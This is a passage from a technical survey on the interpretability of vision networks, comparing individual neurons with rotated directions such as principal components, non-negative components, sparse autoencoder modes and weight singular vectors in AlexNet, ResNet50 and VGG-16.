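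Suppose a neuron's marked regions contain 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 1,500 pixels, and 500 pixels are in both. The union has 1,000 + 1,500 − 500 = 2,000 pixels, so the score is 500/2,000 = 0.25. Bau and colleagues call a neuron a detector for its best-matching concept if the score is above 0.04. In this example, an overlap of 97 pixels would be enough, less than a tenth of the marked area. That is still about 13 times the overlap expected by chance, because a neuron unrelated to lamps would mark about 0.5 percent of the lamp pixels, or 7 or 8 of them.

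The fixed threshold also limits the score for common concepts. A colour that covers a tenth of all pixels can score at most about 0.05, even if every marked pixel has that colour.

Bau and colleagues checked the labels with human raters, using only neurons that people could interpret. In conv5, the raters accepted 71 percent of the automatic labels and 91 percent of descriptions written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 percent.

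A neuron that scores high enough to be called a detector may still pick out mostly images that don't show its concept. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, describe a neuron in another classifier, VGG-16, that scores 0.09 for aeroplanes. With a suitable threshold on its activation, it separates ImageNet's two aeroplane categories from the other 998 with a balanced accuracy of 85.6 percent (the average of its accuracy on aeroplanes and on everything else). If it is equally accurate on both, it would pick out about 145 images from a sample with one image per category, and fewer than two of them would show aeroplanes.

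*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) found the same problem in AlexNet. Even the network's most selective neurons missed many images of their category, responded to many images of other categories, or both. Neurons that Network Dissection had labelled as object detectors in two other networks did no better. These neurons carry information about objects, but one neuron alone is not enough to find the objects.

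### Rotating the basis

Bau and colleagues used the score to test whether neurons are more interpretable than other directions in the layer. If most directions were equally interpretable, rotating the basis would change which concepts appear but not how many. They multiplied the activation vectors from conv5 of an AlexNet trained to recognise 205 kinds of scene by a random 256 × 256 rotation matrix Q. Each new coordinate was a random weighted combination of all 256 neurons, and they scored it as if it were a neuron.

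The rotated basis detected 80 percent fewer distinct concepts than the neurons did. Bau and colleagues also applied fractional powers of Q, which turn the basis only part of the way, and the number of concepts fell as the rotation grew. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet, and the number of concepts dropped in both.

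The rotated network has the same classification accuracy by construction. If f(x) is the layer's output and g is the rest of the network, the rotated network computes g(QᵀQf(x)), which equals g(f(x)) because QᵀQ is the identity matrix.

Zhou and colleagues also froze the convolutional layers, reset the fully connected layers and retrained them, with or without a random rotation between the two sets of layers. Accuracy was 51.7 percent with the rotation and 51.9 percent without it. The fully connected layers can therefore learn to use either basis about equally well, although people find many more labelled concepts in the unrotated one.

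### Why the two experiments disagree

A random direction can have coherent top images even if it mixes many neurons. In a layer of 256 neurons, a random direction of length 1 has a typical weight of about 0.06 per neuron, but its largest weights are close to 0.2. Suppose one such direction gives a weight of 0.2 to a neuron for beds and 0.15 to a neuron for lamps, and each neuron's activation is near 0 except on images of its subject, where it reaches up to 100. The highest-scoring images of beds then score about 20 and those of lamps about 15. The top ten images may all show beds, although the direction also responds to lamps.

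Zhou and colleagues found that for most concepts in AlexNet, the best neuron beat the best rotated direction both by eye and by score. For a few concepts, such as heads, the rotated direction's top images looked highly consistent, but the direction overlapped less with the concept across the whole data set than the neuron did. Szegedy and colleagues looked only at top images, where this difference is hard to see.

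The two studies may also have looked at different layers. Szegedy and colleagues' doubts concerned the neurons of the last feature layer, which is fully connected in AlexNet, while Bau and colleagues rotated a convolutional layer. According to *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), neurons in AlexNet's fully connected hidden layers tend to respond to mixtures, such as a yellow dog and a bathtub. Random directions would more easily match the interpretability of neurons like these. Location matters in language models too. Later work found that the coordinates before an MLP block's output matrix behave differently from those after it.

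Network Dissection can also misjudge directions, because it gives low scores to those that respond to concepts missing from Broden. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) adds that a direction's match to a labelled concept does not always coincide with its interpretability to people. But people chose Broden's concepts without looking at AlexNet's neurons. The list alone could explain the 80 percent drop only if rotated directions responded to coherent but unlabelled things far more often than neurons do. Nobody has ruled this out, but uneven mixing of neurons explains both results more simply.

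*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) measures whether a layer's activation vectors cluster around particular directions, without relying on visual inspection or a list of concepts. In networks whose activation functions were designed to privilege directions other than the neurons, the activations clustered only around those directions. This suggests that neurons are special because of the activation function.

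Some training techniques can weaken the alignment between neurons and concepts. Bau and colleagues added batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's activations during training, to AlexNet. Accuracy rose slightly, from 50.0 to 50.5 percent, but significantly fewer concepts had a detector. The researchers suspect that batch normalisation makes it easier for the network to rotate its basis as it learns.

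### What this means for singular vectors

The singular vectors with one entry per neuron also form a rotated basis, but not a random one. A rotation in 256 dimensions has 256 × 255/2 = 32,640 degrees of freedom, so a few random draws will almost certainly all be far from any particular rotation. The experiment by Bau and colleagues therefore shows that a typical rotation makes the units less interpretable, but not that every rotation does.

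Some rotations can improve on the neurons. In *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*, Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023) searched without concept labels for perpendicular directions, each with its own threshold, such that only a few respond at any position in an image. They then labelled the directions with Bau and colleagues' method, and the new basis scored higher than the neurons in the last convolutional layers of several common classifiers.

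This does not hold for the SVD, which does not favour directions that respond rarely or to only one kind of thing, whether it is applied to weights or to recorded activations.

In *The SVD of Convolutional Weights*, Praggastis, Brown and colleagues (2022) argue for interpreting singular vectors. They accept that neurons are more interpretable than random rotations, and attribute this partly to the nonlinear function. But they reason that an important feature must be amplified to survive through the network, so the directions with the largest singular values should be worth interpreting. They also object to fixed lists of concepts, which assume that people know in advance everything a network might reasonably use. If singular vectors were no more interpretable than random rotations, there would be little reason to think them meaningful. Researchers have since tested AlexNet's principal components.

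### Removing selective neurons

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether the neurons that respond mostly to one category are the ones the network needs. They measured class selectivity as

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is a neuron's average activation on the category that activates it most and μ_rest its average on all the others. A neuron that averages 3 on its favourite category and 1 elsewhere scores (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. A score of 0 means that the neuron's average is the same for every category, and 1 means that it responds to only one.

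They then set neurons to zero one at a time in three networks and measured the effect on the loss. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095, close to zero. In a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective neurons tended to do less damage. The negative correlation came mostly from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, removing selective neurons again did no more damage than removing others.

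Morcos and colleagues warned that methods based on highly selective neurons, including activation maximisation, may be misleading. They added that they had measured selectivity only for categories, so the result might not hold for features.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) showed in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that removing one neuron can greatly reduce accuracy on particular categories while barely changing overall accuracy. They removed a conv5 neuron that responds to beds from an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percent and on bedrooms by 15 percent. Removing a neuron for waterfalls reduced accuracy on that category by 50 percent. Because overall accuracy is an average over 365 categories, a loss of 23 points in one lowers it by only 0.06 points.

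Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a neuron's class selectivity poorly predicts how much removing it lowers overall accuracy, but found that it does predict the loss in the worst-affected category. For more than half of the neurons in conv5, removing the neuron lowered accuracy on some category by over 10 percent. Picking the worst of 365 categories exaggerates such losses, since accuracy on some will fall by chance, but they also picked the worst category when they removed random rotated directions. Removing a random direction lowered accuracy on its worst category less than removing a neuron did.

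Groups of neurons give a clearer result. In 2020, Bau and colleagues measured how well VGG-16 could tell ski resorts from other scenes, on a test where guessing gives 50 percent. The four neurons that mattered most for this task responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing all four lowered accuracy from 81.4 to 64.0 percent, and removing the 20 most important of the layer's 512 neurons lowered it to 53.5 percent. Accuracy across all 365 categories fell only from 53.3 to 52.6 percent. With only those 20 neurons left, accuracy on ski resorts was still 77.7 percent. Bau and colleagues ranked the neurons on training images and measured the changes in accuracy on new ones, so the result is not an accident of how they selected the neurons.

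### Networks trained to avoid selectivity

Ablation shows what a trained network relies on, but not whether it had to learn that solution. If several neurons carry the same information, removing one may have little effect even though the information is essential. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore added a term to the training loss that penalised or rewarded the neurons' average class selectivity.

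Penalising selectivity raised ResNet18's accuracy by over 2 percent on a reduced version of ImageNet. In ResNet20, the penalty could cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without affecting accuracy on CIFAR-10, or by a factor of about 20 with a loss of around 2 percent. Rewarding selectivity made every network worse. In the penalised networks, selectivity was also lower in the directions chosen to maximise it, so the penalty had not simply moved selectivity from single neurons to combinations of neurons.

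In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos extended this into a criticism of single-neuron research in general. They argue that pictures of what a neuron responds to most strongly encourage people to assume that the picture is typical of what activates the neuron, that the neuron has a clearly defined function, and that the neuron is representative of the network. They illustrate the first assumption with an example from Ferenc Huszár. If a neuron responds to random noise, activation maximisation may produce a plain grey square, which is the most probable image under the noise distribution but looks nothing like actual noise.

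A network can rely on selective neurons even if a different network could do without them. Understanding an ordinary AlexNet requires knowing what that network uses, which the ablations by Zhou and colleagues and Bau and colleagues test directly. Selectivity may also help a network learn. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity is important during the first passes through the training data.

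Class selectivity is also a poor measure of selectivity for the concepts that interest most researchers. A neuron that responds only to trees can help to recognise many kinds of scene, so its class selectivity may be low. In VGG-16, the neurons that mattered to the most categories also matched concepts best. The training penalty of Leavitt and Morcos acts on selectivity for categories, so it does not show that networks can do without neurons that match concepts.

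Leavitt and Morcos also proposed a stricter test of neurons against directions. A researcher would remove neurons selective for a feature such as curves, then remove a combination of neurons chosen to represent the same feature, and compare how much each removal reduces accuracy on images that contain it. Zhou and colleagues compared neurons only with random directions, which is a much weaker test than using directions chosen to represent a feature. In VGG-16, several neurons match aeroplanes and several match heads, so a direction combining the neurons for one of these features might well matter more than any single neuron.

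## Neurons compared with layer-wide components in AlexNet and ResNet50

A random rotation of an AlexNet layer gives units that are harder to interpret than its neurons, but directions fitted to the layer's activations might be easier. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, compared AlexNet's neurons with its principal components. They judged explanations by completeness, or how accurately they reflect what the network does, and interpretability, or how much sense they make to people. The equation for a layer, for example, is perfectly complete but not interpretable. They concluded that the most important components give more complete and interpretable explanations than the most important neurons, and that methods for explaining networks like AlexNet should not use neurons as the basis.

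### Rows of image patches

Dey and colleagues ran ImageNet photographs through AlexNet and recorded one activation vector per photograph for each layer, before ReLU. A convolutional layer has a vector at every position in the image, so they picked a position at random. They then computed the principal components of the recorded vectors.

To show what a component stands for, they chose values of t between the lowest and highest that occurred along it. For each value, the target is the vector

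a(t) = μ + tv

where μ is the average activation vector and v is the component's direction. Everything except the chosen component stays at its average. They then searched ImageNet for the patches whose activation vectors lie closest to the target. The result is a row of patches that runs from one end of the component to the other. They made rows for neurons in the same way.

In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, an earlier study of InceptionV1, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) instead synthesised an image for each point by searching for one whose activation vectors pointed in the same direction as the target. They got no further than the network's first two layers. In *Studying CNN representations through activation dimensionality reduction and visualization*, Dey (2021) describes the newer method as simpler and much better, and says it made every layer of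 AlexNet accessible.

A row shows a unit's whole range, including its negative end, whereas activation maximisation shows only one extreme. The top images for a direction can also differ from the average in many other ways, so Dey and colleagues chose patches near the target to limit those differences.

### Variance covered

AlexNet's first fully connected layer, fc1, has 4,096 neurons. Dey and colleagues found that the first 42 principal components cover 80 percent of the variance in its activations. Reaching 80 percent with individual neurons takes the 2,782 that vary most. If all the neurons varied equally, reaching 80 percent would take 3,277, so the variance is spread almost evenly across them.

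The first k principal components were certain to cover at least as much variance as any k neurons, because no other set of k perpendicular directions covers more. Only the size of the gap is informative about AlexNet, and it shows that the activations of neurons in fc1 are strongly correlated.

The two-neuron layer, in which A computes 2x₁ + x₂ and B computes x₁ + 2x₂, shows the same kind of gap on a small scale. If the inputs have variance 1 in every direction, each neuron has variance 5 before ReLU, which is 50 percent of the total of 10. The component along the sum direction has variance 9, or 90 percent of the total.

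However, this method counts only a neuron's own variance. A and B have a correlation of 0.8, so A's value also predicts 64 percent of the variance in B. If that is included, A accounts for 82 percent of the layer's variance, not far below the component. Principal components are uncorrelated, so their figures would stay the same. Far fewer than 2,782 neurons may therefore predict 80 percent of the variance in fc1.

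Rescaling a neuron and compensating in the next layer also changes the neuron's variance without changing what the network computes. If A's weights are ten times as large, A has a variance of 500 out of a total of 505, so A alone accounts for 99 percent. Because Dey and colleagues recorded activations before ReLU, their figures also include variation that the next layer never receives. For example, a neuron whose value before ReLU varies between −5 and −1 adds to the variance, although ReLU turns all of these values into 0.

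### Accuracy lost as units are removed

The second test of completeness avoids some of these problems by using the network's output. Dey and colleagues removed more and more units from a layer, starting with those of highest variance, and measured AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet. They also removed them in the opposite order. In most layers, removing the top components reduced accuracy faster than removing the top neurons.

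This shows that the high-variance components carry information AlexNet needs. It is weaker evidence against neurons, because removing the same number of components and neurons removes different amounts of activity. Removing the first 42 components from fc1 removes 80 percent of its variance, while removing 42 of its 4,096 neurons removes very little. It would be fairer to compare removing 42 components with removing 2,782 neurons.

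Ranking by variance also suits components better than neurons, because the neurons that vary most may not be the ones that matter most. In their test on ski resorts, Bau and colleagues instead ranked neurons by the effect of removing each one.

### Telling ordered rows from shuffled ones

In the test of interpretability, 22 people saw the row of patches for each component or neuron twice, once in the correct order and once shuffled, and chose the row that changed coherently from left to right. Guessing would be right half the time. Dey and colleagues found that, on average, people were more accurate with components than with neurons in every layer of AlexNet, with the largest differences in conv2, fc1 and fc2. The last two are fully connected layers, where earlier researchers had found neurons that respond to mixtures of unrelated things.

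Recognising an order is easier than understanding what a unit represents. A row that changes from dark patches to bright ones, or from dogs to buildings, is easy to put in order even if the direction combines several properties. The participants did not have to say what was changing or predict the unit's activation on a new image.

The method of choosing patches probably also favoured the components. A patch counts as close to the target if its whole activation vector is close, so a neuron or component affects the choice only in proportion to its share of the layer's variation. In fc1, that share averages 1.9 percent for the first 42 components and 0.03 percent for the top 2,782 neurons. When the target moves along a neuron, the other 4,095 coordinates largely determine which patches are nearest, so the row may look disordered even if the neuron responds to something obvious. Sorting photographs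 by the neuron's own activation would have shown better what it does, but would not have held the other neurons near their averages.

Dey and colleagues also made component rows for two ResNets and a vision transformer, but compared components with neurons only in AlexNet.

### Contributions to the output

A direction can have high variance without affecting the output. Suppose the layer after neurons A and B computes y = A − B, and the sum direction covers 90 percent of the variance before ReLU. As long as both neurons are active, moving along the sum direction changes A and B equally, so y does not change. The output then depends only on the difference direction, which covers the other 10 percent of the variance.

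Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, proposed a method called CODEC that decomposes what neurons contribute to the output instead of their activations. In its simplest form, a neuron's contribution is

c = h × ∂y/∂h

where h is the neuron's activation and ∂y/∂h is how much the output y changes for a small change in h. For the input (1, 1), neurons A and B both have an activation of 3, but A contributes 3 to y and B contributes −3. The derivative at a single point can be noisy, so Melander and colleagues average it over ten steps between a baseline and the actual input, a technique called Integrated Gradients. The contributions then add up to the output. For an image classifier, they take y to be the score of whichever category the network ranks first.

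They computed the contributions of neurons in many layers of ResNet-50 on the 50,000 images of ImageNet's validation set. To measure how many neurons share the work on an image, they used the Hoyer index, which for a vector d with p entries is

H(d) = (√p − ‖d‖₁/‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1)

where ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the entries' absolute values and ‖d‖₂ is the vector's length. The index is 1 if only one entry differs from zero and 0 if all the entries are equally large. It was higher for contributions than for activations in every layer, so many neurons that respond to an image have little effect on the network's answer. In later layers the contributions became even sparser.

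They then averaged the contributions over each category and found that covering 95 percent of the variance took more principal components for these averages than for the activations. A few components may therefore describe most of a layer's activity and still miss much of the variety in how the layer affects the output.

Contributions also show when an active neuron counts against the answer. In the early layers of ResNet-50, neurons that contributed strongly for the answer at some image positions tended to contribute strongly against it at others. This relationship weakened with depth, and neurons in late layers contributed more consistently either for or against it.

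CODEC's last step uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to rewrite the contributions as combinations of a few "modes". Each mode is a list of non-negative weights, one per neuron, and there are three times as many modes as neurons. For comparison, Melander and colleagues trained a second SAE on the activations. The modes from contributions matched ImageNet's categories better than the modes from activations did, especially in intermediate layers. They also matched the categories better than single neurons did.

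Some of this advantage follows from how contributions are defined. They use the derivative of the top category's score, and this derivative differs between categories, so contributions carry information about the network's answer that the activations alone may lack. The SAE was not trained on category labels, but using the top category's score as y gave it similar information.

The removal experiments are more convincing. For each category, Melander and colleagues found the best-matching mode and removed the neurons with the largest weights in it. Removing 2 percent of a layer's neurons, chosen from the two modes that best matched "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy on that category and left others largely unaffected. When they kept only the selected neurons, the network could recognise black widows and little else. Across all 1,000 categories, they needed to remove fewer neurons to destroy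 a category's accuracy when they selected neurons using contributions rather than activations. Contributions also worked better than activations in a vision transformer, but removal was less effective there overall.

CODEC was compared with an SAE and studied mainly on a different network, so its results do not directly test the principal components of Dey and colleagues. Its modes, as analysed, also leave out negative contributions, so they describe only what supports an answer. The results give a reason to rank units by their effect on the output, but they do not favour directions over neurons in general, because the experimenters used each mode to choose which individual neurons to remove.

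### What perpendicular directions can miss

Principal components must be perpendicular, but a network's features need not be. Suppose two unrelated features have directions 60 degrees apart and vary equally. The first principal component lies halfway between them, explains 75 percent of the variance and responds equally to both. The second is the difference between the two features. Together the components describe the activations perfectly, but neither corresponds to a feature.

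In the 2020 study, Dey and colleagues tried several decompositions on filters whose properties they knew. They built a layer of 28 Gabor filters, which are small striped patterns that fade towards the edges. The filters differed in frequency (how closely spaced the stripes are), angle, and phase (where the light and dark stripes fall). A good method should find a direction for each property. Principal component analysis with either three or six components found frequency and phase but missed angle.

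Independent component analysis (ICA) found all three properties. ICA looks for directions whose values are statistically independent, so that knowing one gives no information about another. The directions do not have to be perpendicular, which Dey and colleagues suggest may be why ICA succeeded. Non-negative factorisation found none of the properties. Its images hardly changed along a component, which they tentatively attribute to the method's ban on negative values.

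They then studied the first two layers of InceptionV1, where other researchers had already sorted the neurons by hand into groups such as edge and colour detectors. Based on these groups, they expected to find seven properties in each layer. ICA with 16 components found all seven in both layers. Principal component analysis missed frequency and the contrast between green and red in the first layer, and only the colour contrast in the second.

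The results depend on how the researchers interpreted the images. They knew which properties they hoped to see, and they warn that this invites confirmation bias. Perpendicularity may not be the whole explanation. As stripes rotate, different filters become active one after another, so the activation vector follows a curve, which no straight line can match exactly. But ICA also uses straight lines, and it found the angle.

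The comparison with AlexNet's neurons used principal components rather than ICA, although ICA had done better in these tests. ICA's components have no natural order of importance, which would have made it harder to choose which to show people first.

A recent physics study appears at first to show another drawback of principal components. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides et al., 2026) examines PolarBERT, a transformer used to work out where neutrinos came from. Its input is a list of light pulses recorded by IceCube, a detector in the Antarctic ice, and it summarises each event in a vector of 256 numbers. Pulses that the detector did not fully digitise carry an "auxiliary" flag and are more likely to be noise.

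The tenth principal component of the summary vectors tracks both how clean an event is and how many auxiliary pulses it has. An SAE with 1,024 directions has one direction for bright, clean events and another for events made up mostly of auxiliary pulses. The direction for bright, clean events gives a bright, clean event a higher value than a dim, auxiliary one 91 percent of the time. When the researchers compared only events with similar brightness, pulse counts and directions, this fell to 79 percent, still well above chance.

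Clean events and auxiliary events are opposite ends of one scale, the share of auxiliary pulses. One principal component can represent both ends because its values can be positive or negative, but the SAE's activations cannot be negative, so it needs a separate direction for each end. Splitting the scale makes the two kinds of event easier to study, but one component may describe how PolarBERT arranges them just as well. The SAE's version was also less stable. When Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues trained four SAEs from different random starting points, the direction for auxiliary events passed their checks in only one.

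They also found that the interpretable directions hardly affect PolarBERT's estimate of where the neutrino came from. Replacing the entire summary vector with its average changed the estimate by 56 degrees. Removing the direction for bright, clean events raised the error by 0.034 degrees, about the same as removing unrelated directions that were active equally often (0.024 degrees). Removing a direction that failed their checks for a clear physical meaning raised the error on bright, clean events by 15 degrees. But a new output they trained to predict the size of PolarBERT's error did use the interpretable directions, so whether a direction matters depends on which output is measured.

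### Neurons and non-negative components in ResNet50 and VGG16

The comparison with AlexNet's components had 22 participants. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) recruited 481 people online to compare neurons with non-negative components, and 392 people passed the attention checks and finished the task.

Non-negative factorisation describes activations as sums of components that never cancel. Colin and colleagues preferred it to an SAE because they recorded activations after ReLU, which are never negative, and because SAEs are more sensitive to training settings.

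The researchers began with 80 neurons from each network, spread over 43 layers of ResNet50 and 11 layers of VGG16. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most and factored the whole layer's activations on those images into ten components. They kept the component that was most often the strongest, reasoning that it should isolate the most common pattern if the neuron responds to several.

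Each participant saw either neurons or components. They did the task from Borowski and colleagues, choosing which of two new photographs activated a unit more strongly, with strongly activating and contrasting photographs as references. In the first experiment, on ResNet50, participants were right 83.5 ± 1.4 percent of the time with components and 78.8 ± 1.5 percent with neurons.

Colin and colleagues noticed that people in their trials could sometimes find the answer without seeing the pattern. If the contrasting photographs all show monkeys and one of the new photographs does too, a participant can pick the other one knowing only that the neuron is not a monkey detector. This problem also affects earlier experiments with the same task, including the comparison of nine image models by Zimmermann and colleagues.

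In the second experiment, Colin and colleagues chose contrasting photographs from the same categories as the strongly activating ones. When there were too few, they used broader categories, such as dogs in general instead of one breed. With this control, accuracy on ResNet50 rose slightly to 85.1 percent for components and fell to 76.2 percent for neurons, widening the gap from 4.7 to 8.9 points. When they inspected the new trials, they found that the control had only partly worked. A third experiment applied the same control to VGG16, where people scored 81.5 percent with components and 77.1 percent with neurons.

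Components were easier to interpret in deeper layers. The correlation between a layer's depth and people's accuracy was 0.35 in ResNet50 and 0.38 in VGG16. For neurons it was 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was significant after correction for multiple tests. Colin and colleagues conclude that the advantage of components grows with depth. The evidence for this is weaker than for the overall advantage. The correlations were significant for components but not for neurons, which does not show that the two differ, and in VGG16 they are fairly close.

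The components also affected the networks' answers. Colin and colleagues multiplied each unit's activation by the output's sensitivity to that activation, much as in the simplest form of CODEC, and averaged over the 300 images. Components and neurons did not differ significantly on this measure in ResNet50, and components mattered slightly more in VGG16. Both this check and the task with people used mainly images that activate a unit strongly. Oikarinen and Weng found that such images accounted for little of a neuron's total effect.

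The comparison favours components for a reason that has little to do with their being directions. If a neuron responds to both cats and cars, its top images will be a mixture, and the component may capture only the cats. Its images are then easier to recognise, but they leave out the cars, so explaining the neuron fully would take at least one more component. Nobody measured how much of the neuron's behaviour the chosen component accounts for. The components also came from separate factorisations, each on one neuron's top images, so they do not form a single description of the layer. Colin and colleagues leave factorising a layer's full activations to future work.

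### Why ResNet50 looked more interpretable in one basis

ResNet50 and VGG16 were about equally interpretable when the units were neurons, at 76.2 and 77.1 percent respectively. When the units were components, ResNet50 scored higher, at 85.1 percent to VGG16's 81.5 percent. In an earlier automated version of the test, which used only neurons, VGG16 scored slightly higher, at 89.3 percent to ResNet50's 87.4 percent.

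Colin and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two networks spread patterns over neurons. They computed the Hoyer index of each component's weights, which is 1 if the component is a single neuron and 0 if it uses all the neurons equally. The average was 0.40 for ResNet50 and 0.45 for VGG16. If a network spreads its patterns over more neurons, looking at one neuron at a time should make it seem less interpretable than it is.

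The difference in the index is statistically significant but small. In a layer of 256 neurons, a component with equal weights on 100 neurons and none on the rest would score 0.40, and one with equal weights on 86 would score 0.45. By this measure, components in both networks are far from being single neurons.

A low index also doesn't prove superposition. A layer could spread its features over many neurons without having more features than neurons, for instance if training had rotated the basis. The March 2026 preprint says that ResNet50 has greater superposition, but the published version's abstract says only that ResNet50's representations are more distributed and potentially more superposed.

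ResNet50 and VGG16 also differ in depth, width and architecture, so the comparison cannot show that the spread over neurons caused the change in ranking. But the change is a reason to doubt rankings of networks based only on neurons. For example, the newer models that Zimmermann and colleagues compared with InceptionV1 might have done better if people had seen components instead of neurons.

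## Singular vectors of the convolutional weights of VGG-16

Praggastis and colleagues worked out how to decompose a convolutional layer using only its weights, and applied the method to VGG-16, a classifier from 2014 with 13 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. Unlike the principal components of AlexNet and the non-negative components of ResNet50, the resulting directions don't depend on which photographs are run through the network. The researchers still needed images to find out what each direction responds to.

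### From filters to a matrix

The weights of a fully connected layer already form a matrix, but those of a convolutional layer form a four-dimensional array, or tensor. The tensor consists of d filters, each covering c input channels and a k by k square of positions. At each position in the image, the layer takes the patch of ck² numbers under the filters. For each filter, it multiplies the patch and the filter entry by entry and adds up the products, which gives one number for each of the d output channels.

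Praggastis and colleagues write each filter as a single row of ck² numbers, and the rows form a d by ck² matrix W. If x is an input patch written as a column, Wx is the layer's output at that position before the shift and ReLU. In VGG-16's second layer, each of the 64 filters covers 3 by 3 positions in 64 input channels, so W is 64 by 576 and has at most 64 singular values.

Each term of the SVD has an input direction v, which can be reshaped into a small filter, and an output direction u, which is a weighted combination of the layer's channels. The layer is equivalent to applying the filters v, multiplying the resulting maps by the singular values, and mixing them with the weights in the u's. Praggastis and colleagues show these steps in a small network they trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Its first layer has 32 filters of 3 by 3 pixels and one input channel, so the matrix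 is 32 by 9 and all 32 channels are mixtures of the same nine maps.

One can also write a convolution as a matrix by treating the whole image as a single vector and giving the matrix a separate copy of every filter for every position. For VGG-16's second layer, this matrix has about 3.2 million singular values instead of 64. *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (2018), by Sedghi, Gupta and Long, shows how to compute them without building the matrix. A Fourier transform splits the matrix into one small matrix for each spatial frequency, and the singular values of the small matrices together are those of the large one. *LFA applied to CNNs* (2025), by van Betteray, Rottmann and Kahl, gives a faster version of this calculation.

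Praggastis and colleagues reject the larger matrix because it obscures that a convolution does the same thing to every patch. Using it also means comparing each filter with shifted copies of the others, and they see no clear meaning in those comparisons. The Fourier calculation suggests that the larger matrix is also poorly suited to describing local features such as an eye, because each of its singular vectors can be written as a wave across the whole image if the image's edges wrap around.

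Their numerical evidence builds on work by Martin and Mahoney on fully connected layers. In well-trained networks, the squared singular values tend to have a heavy tail, meaning that a few are far larger than the rest. Martin and Mahoney fit a power law to the tail of each layer and combine the exponents into one number for the network:

α̂ = Σ α log λ_max

where α is a layer's exponent and λ_max its largest squared singular value. A lower α̂ goes with better accuracy on new data. Praggastis and colleagues computed α̂ for three families of ImageNet classifiers and found that it predicted accuracy much better with the flattened matrix than with the larger one. In VGG-16's first layer, only the flattened matrix had a heavy tail.

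In VGG-16's other layers, neither matrix consistently has the lower exponent, which Martin and Mahoney associate with a better-regularised layer. The flattened matrix has the lower exponent in layers 2 to 6 (1.66 against 4.63 in layer 2), but the larger matrix does in layers 7 to 13 (1.75 against 4.02 in layer 13). Even if a matrix's singular values predict accuracy, people may not be able to interpret its singular vectors.

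The flattened matrix also describes only what a layer does to one patch at a time. Neighbouring patches overlap, so their contents constrain one another. Van Betteray and colleagues note that this matrix gives only a loose upper bound on the largest singular value of the whole operation. It is reasonable to use it to find which local patterns a layer amplifies, but it does not show how much the layer can amplify a whole image.

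### Signals and the classes that share them

Praggastis and colleagues define the signal of a patch x along the singular vector vᵢ as

sᵢ(vᵢ · x)

which is the component of the patch along vᵢ, multiplied by the singular value. The signal vector of an image has one entry for each singular vector of a layer, and each entry is the average signal over all the patches in the image.

Averaging loses position. In an image with 100 patches, a signal of 10 in one patch and 0 in the others gives the same average as a signal of 0.1 everywhere, and a positive signal in one place can cancel a negative one elsewhere. Praggastis and colleagues acknowledge that the summary is coarse. It is coarser than it may appear, because the signal is a linear function of the patch, so the average signal equals the signal of the average patch. Apart from small edge effects, that patch contains only the average activation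 of each input channel. Two images with the same average activation in each channel will therefore have nearly the same signal vector, even if their activations are arranged differently.

To connect singular vectors with classes, Praggastis and colleagues call a vector significant for an image if its average signal is above a threshold, such as the 85th percentile of all signals in the layer. A vector is significant for a class if it is significant for most of the class's images, usually at least 75 percent. They represent the result as a hypergraph, a graph whose edges can join any number of points. Each point is a singular vector, and each class is an edge that joins all the vectors significant for it.

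Singular vectors that belong to exactly the same classes form a group. A group counts as more general than another if its classes include all of the other group's classes and more. The groups therefore form a hierarchy, from features that many classes share to features that distinguish a few classes.

The hypergraph uses only positive signals, which Praggastis and colleagues found more informative than negative ones. But a singular vector's sign is arbitrary, and the opposite sign could have linked the vector to different classes. Including both signs as separate points would avoid this problem.

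### What the singular vectors respond to

In the second layer of the MNIST network, ten singular vectors were significant for at least one digit, and they formed four groups. One group was significant for all ten digits. Another contained two vectors that responded to large black areas, one of them most strongly where the black lay just left of the white stroke. A vector in a third group responded to patches with more white and only narrow black bands at the edges. Praggastis and colleagues concluded that the layer separates images partly by how much of each image is background. An average over the image can capture this property well, but it might miss others that depend on where the strokes are.

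They describe signals as enhanced if the singular value is above 1 and suppressed if it is below. But 1 has no special meaning in a ReLU network, because rescaling a layer and compensating in the next doesn't change the output.

To visualize a singular vector, Praggastis and colleagues used the search method from *Feature Visualization*, including its random transformations, to find an image that maximizes the total signal. The total signal along vᵢ equals the sum over all positions of the layer's channels weighted by uᵢ, so the method treats a singular vector like any other combination of channels. Maximizing this total can spread a pattern across the whole picture, even if real images contain it in only one place. They therefore also looked at the dataset images with the strongest signals and at heatmaps showing where in an image the signal was strong.

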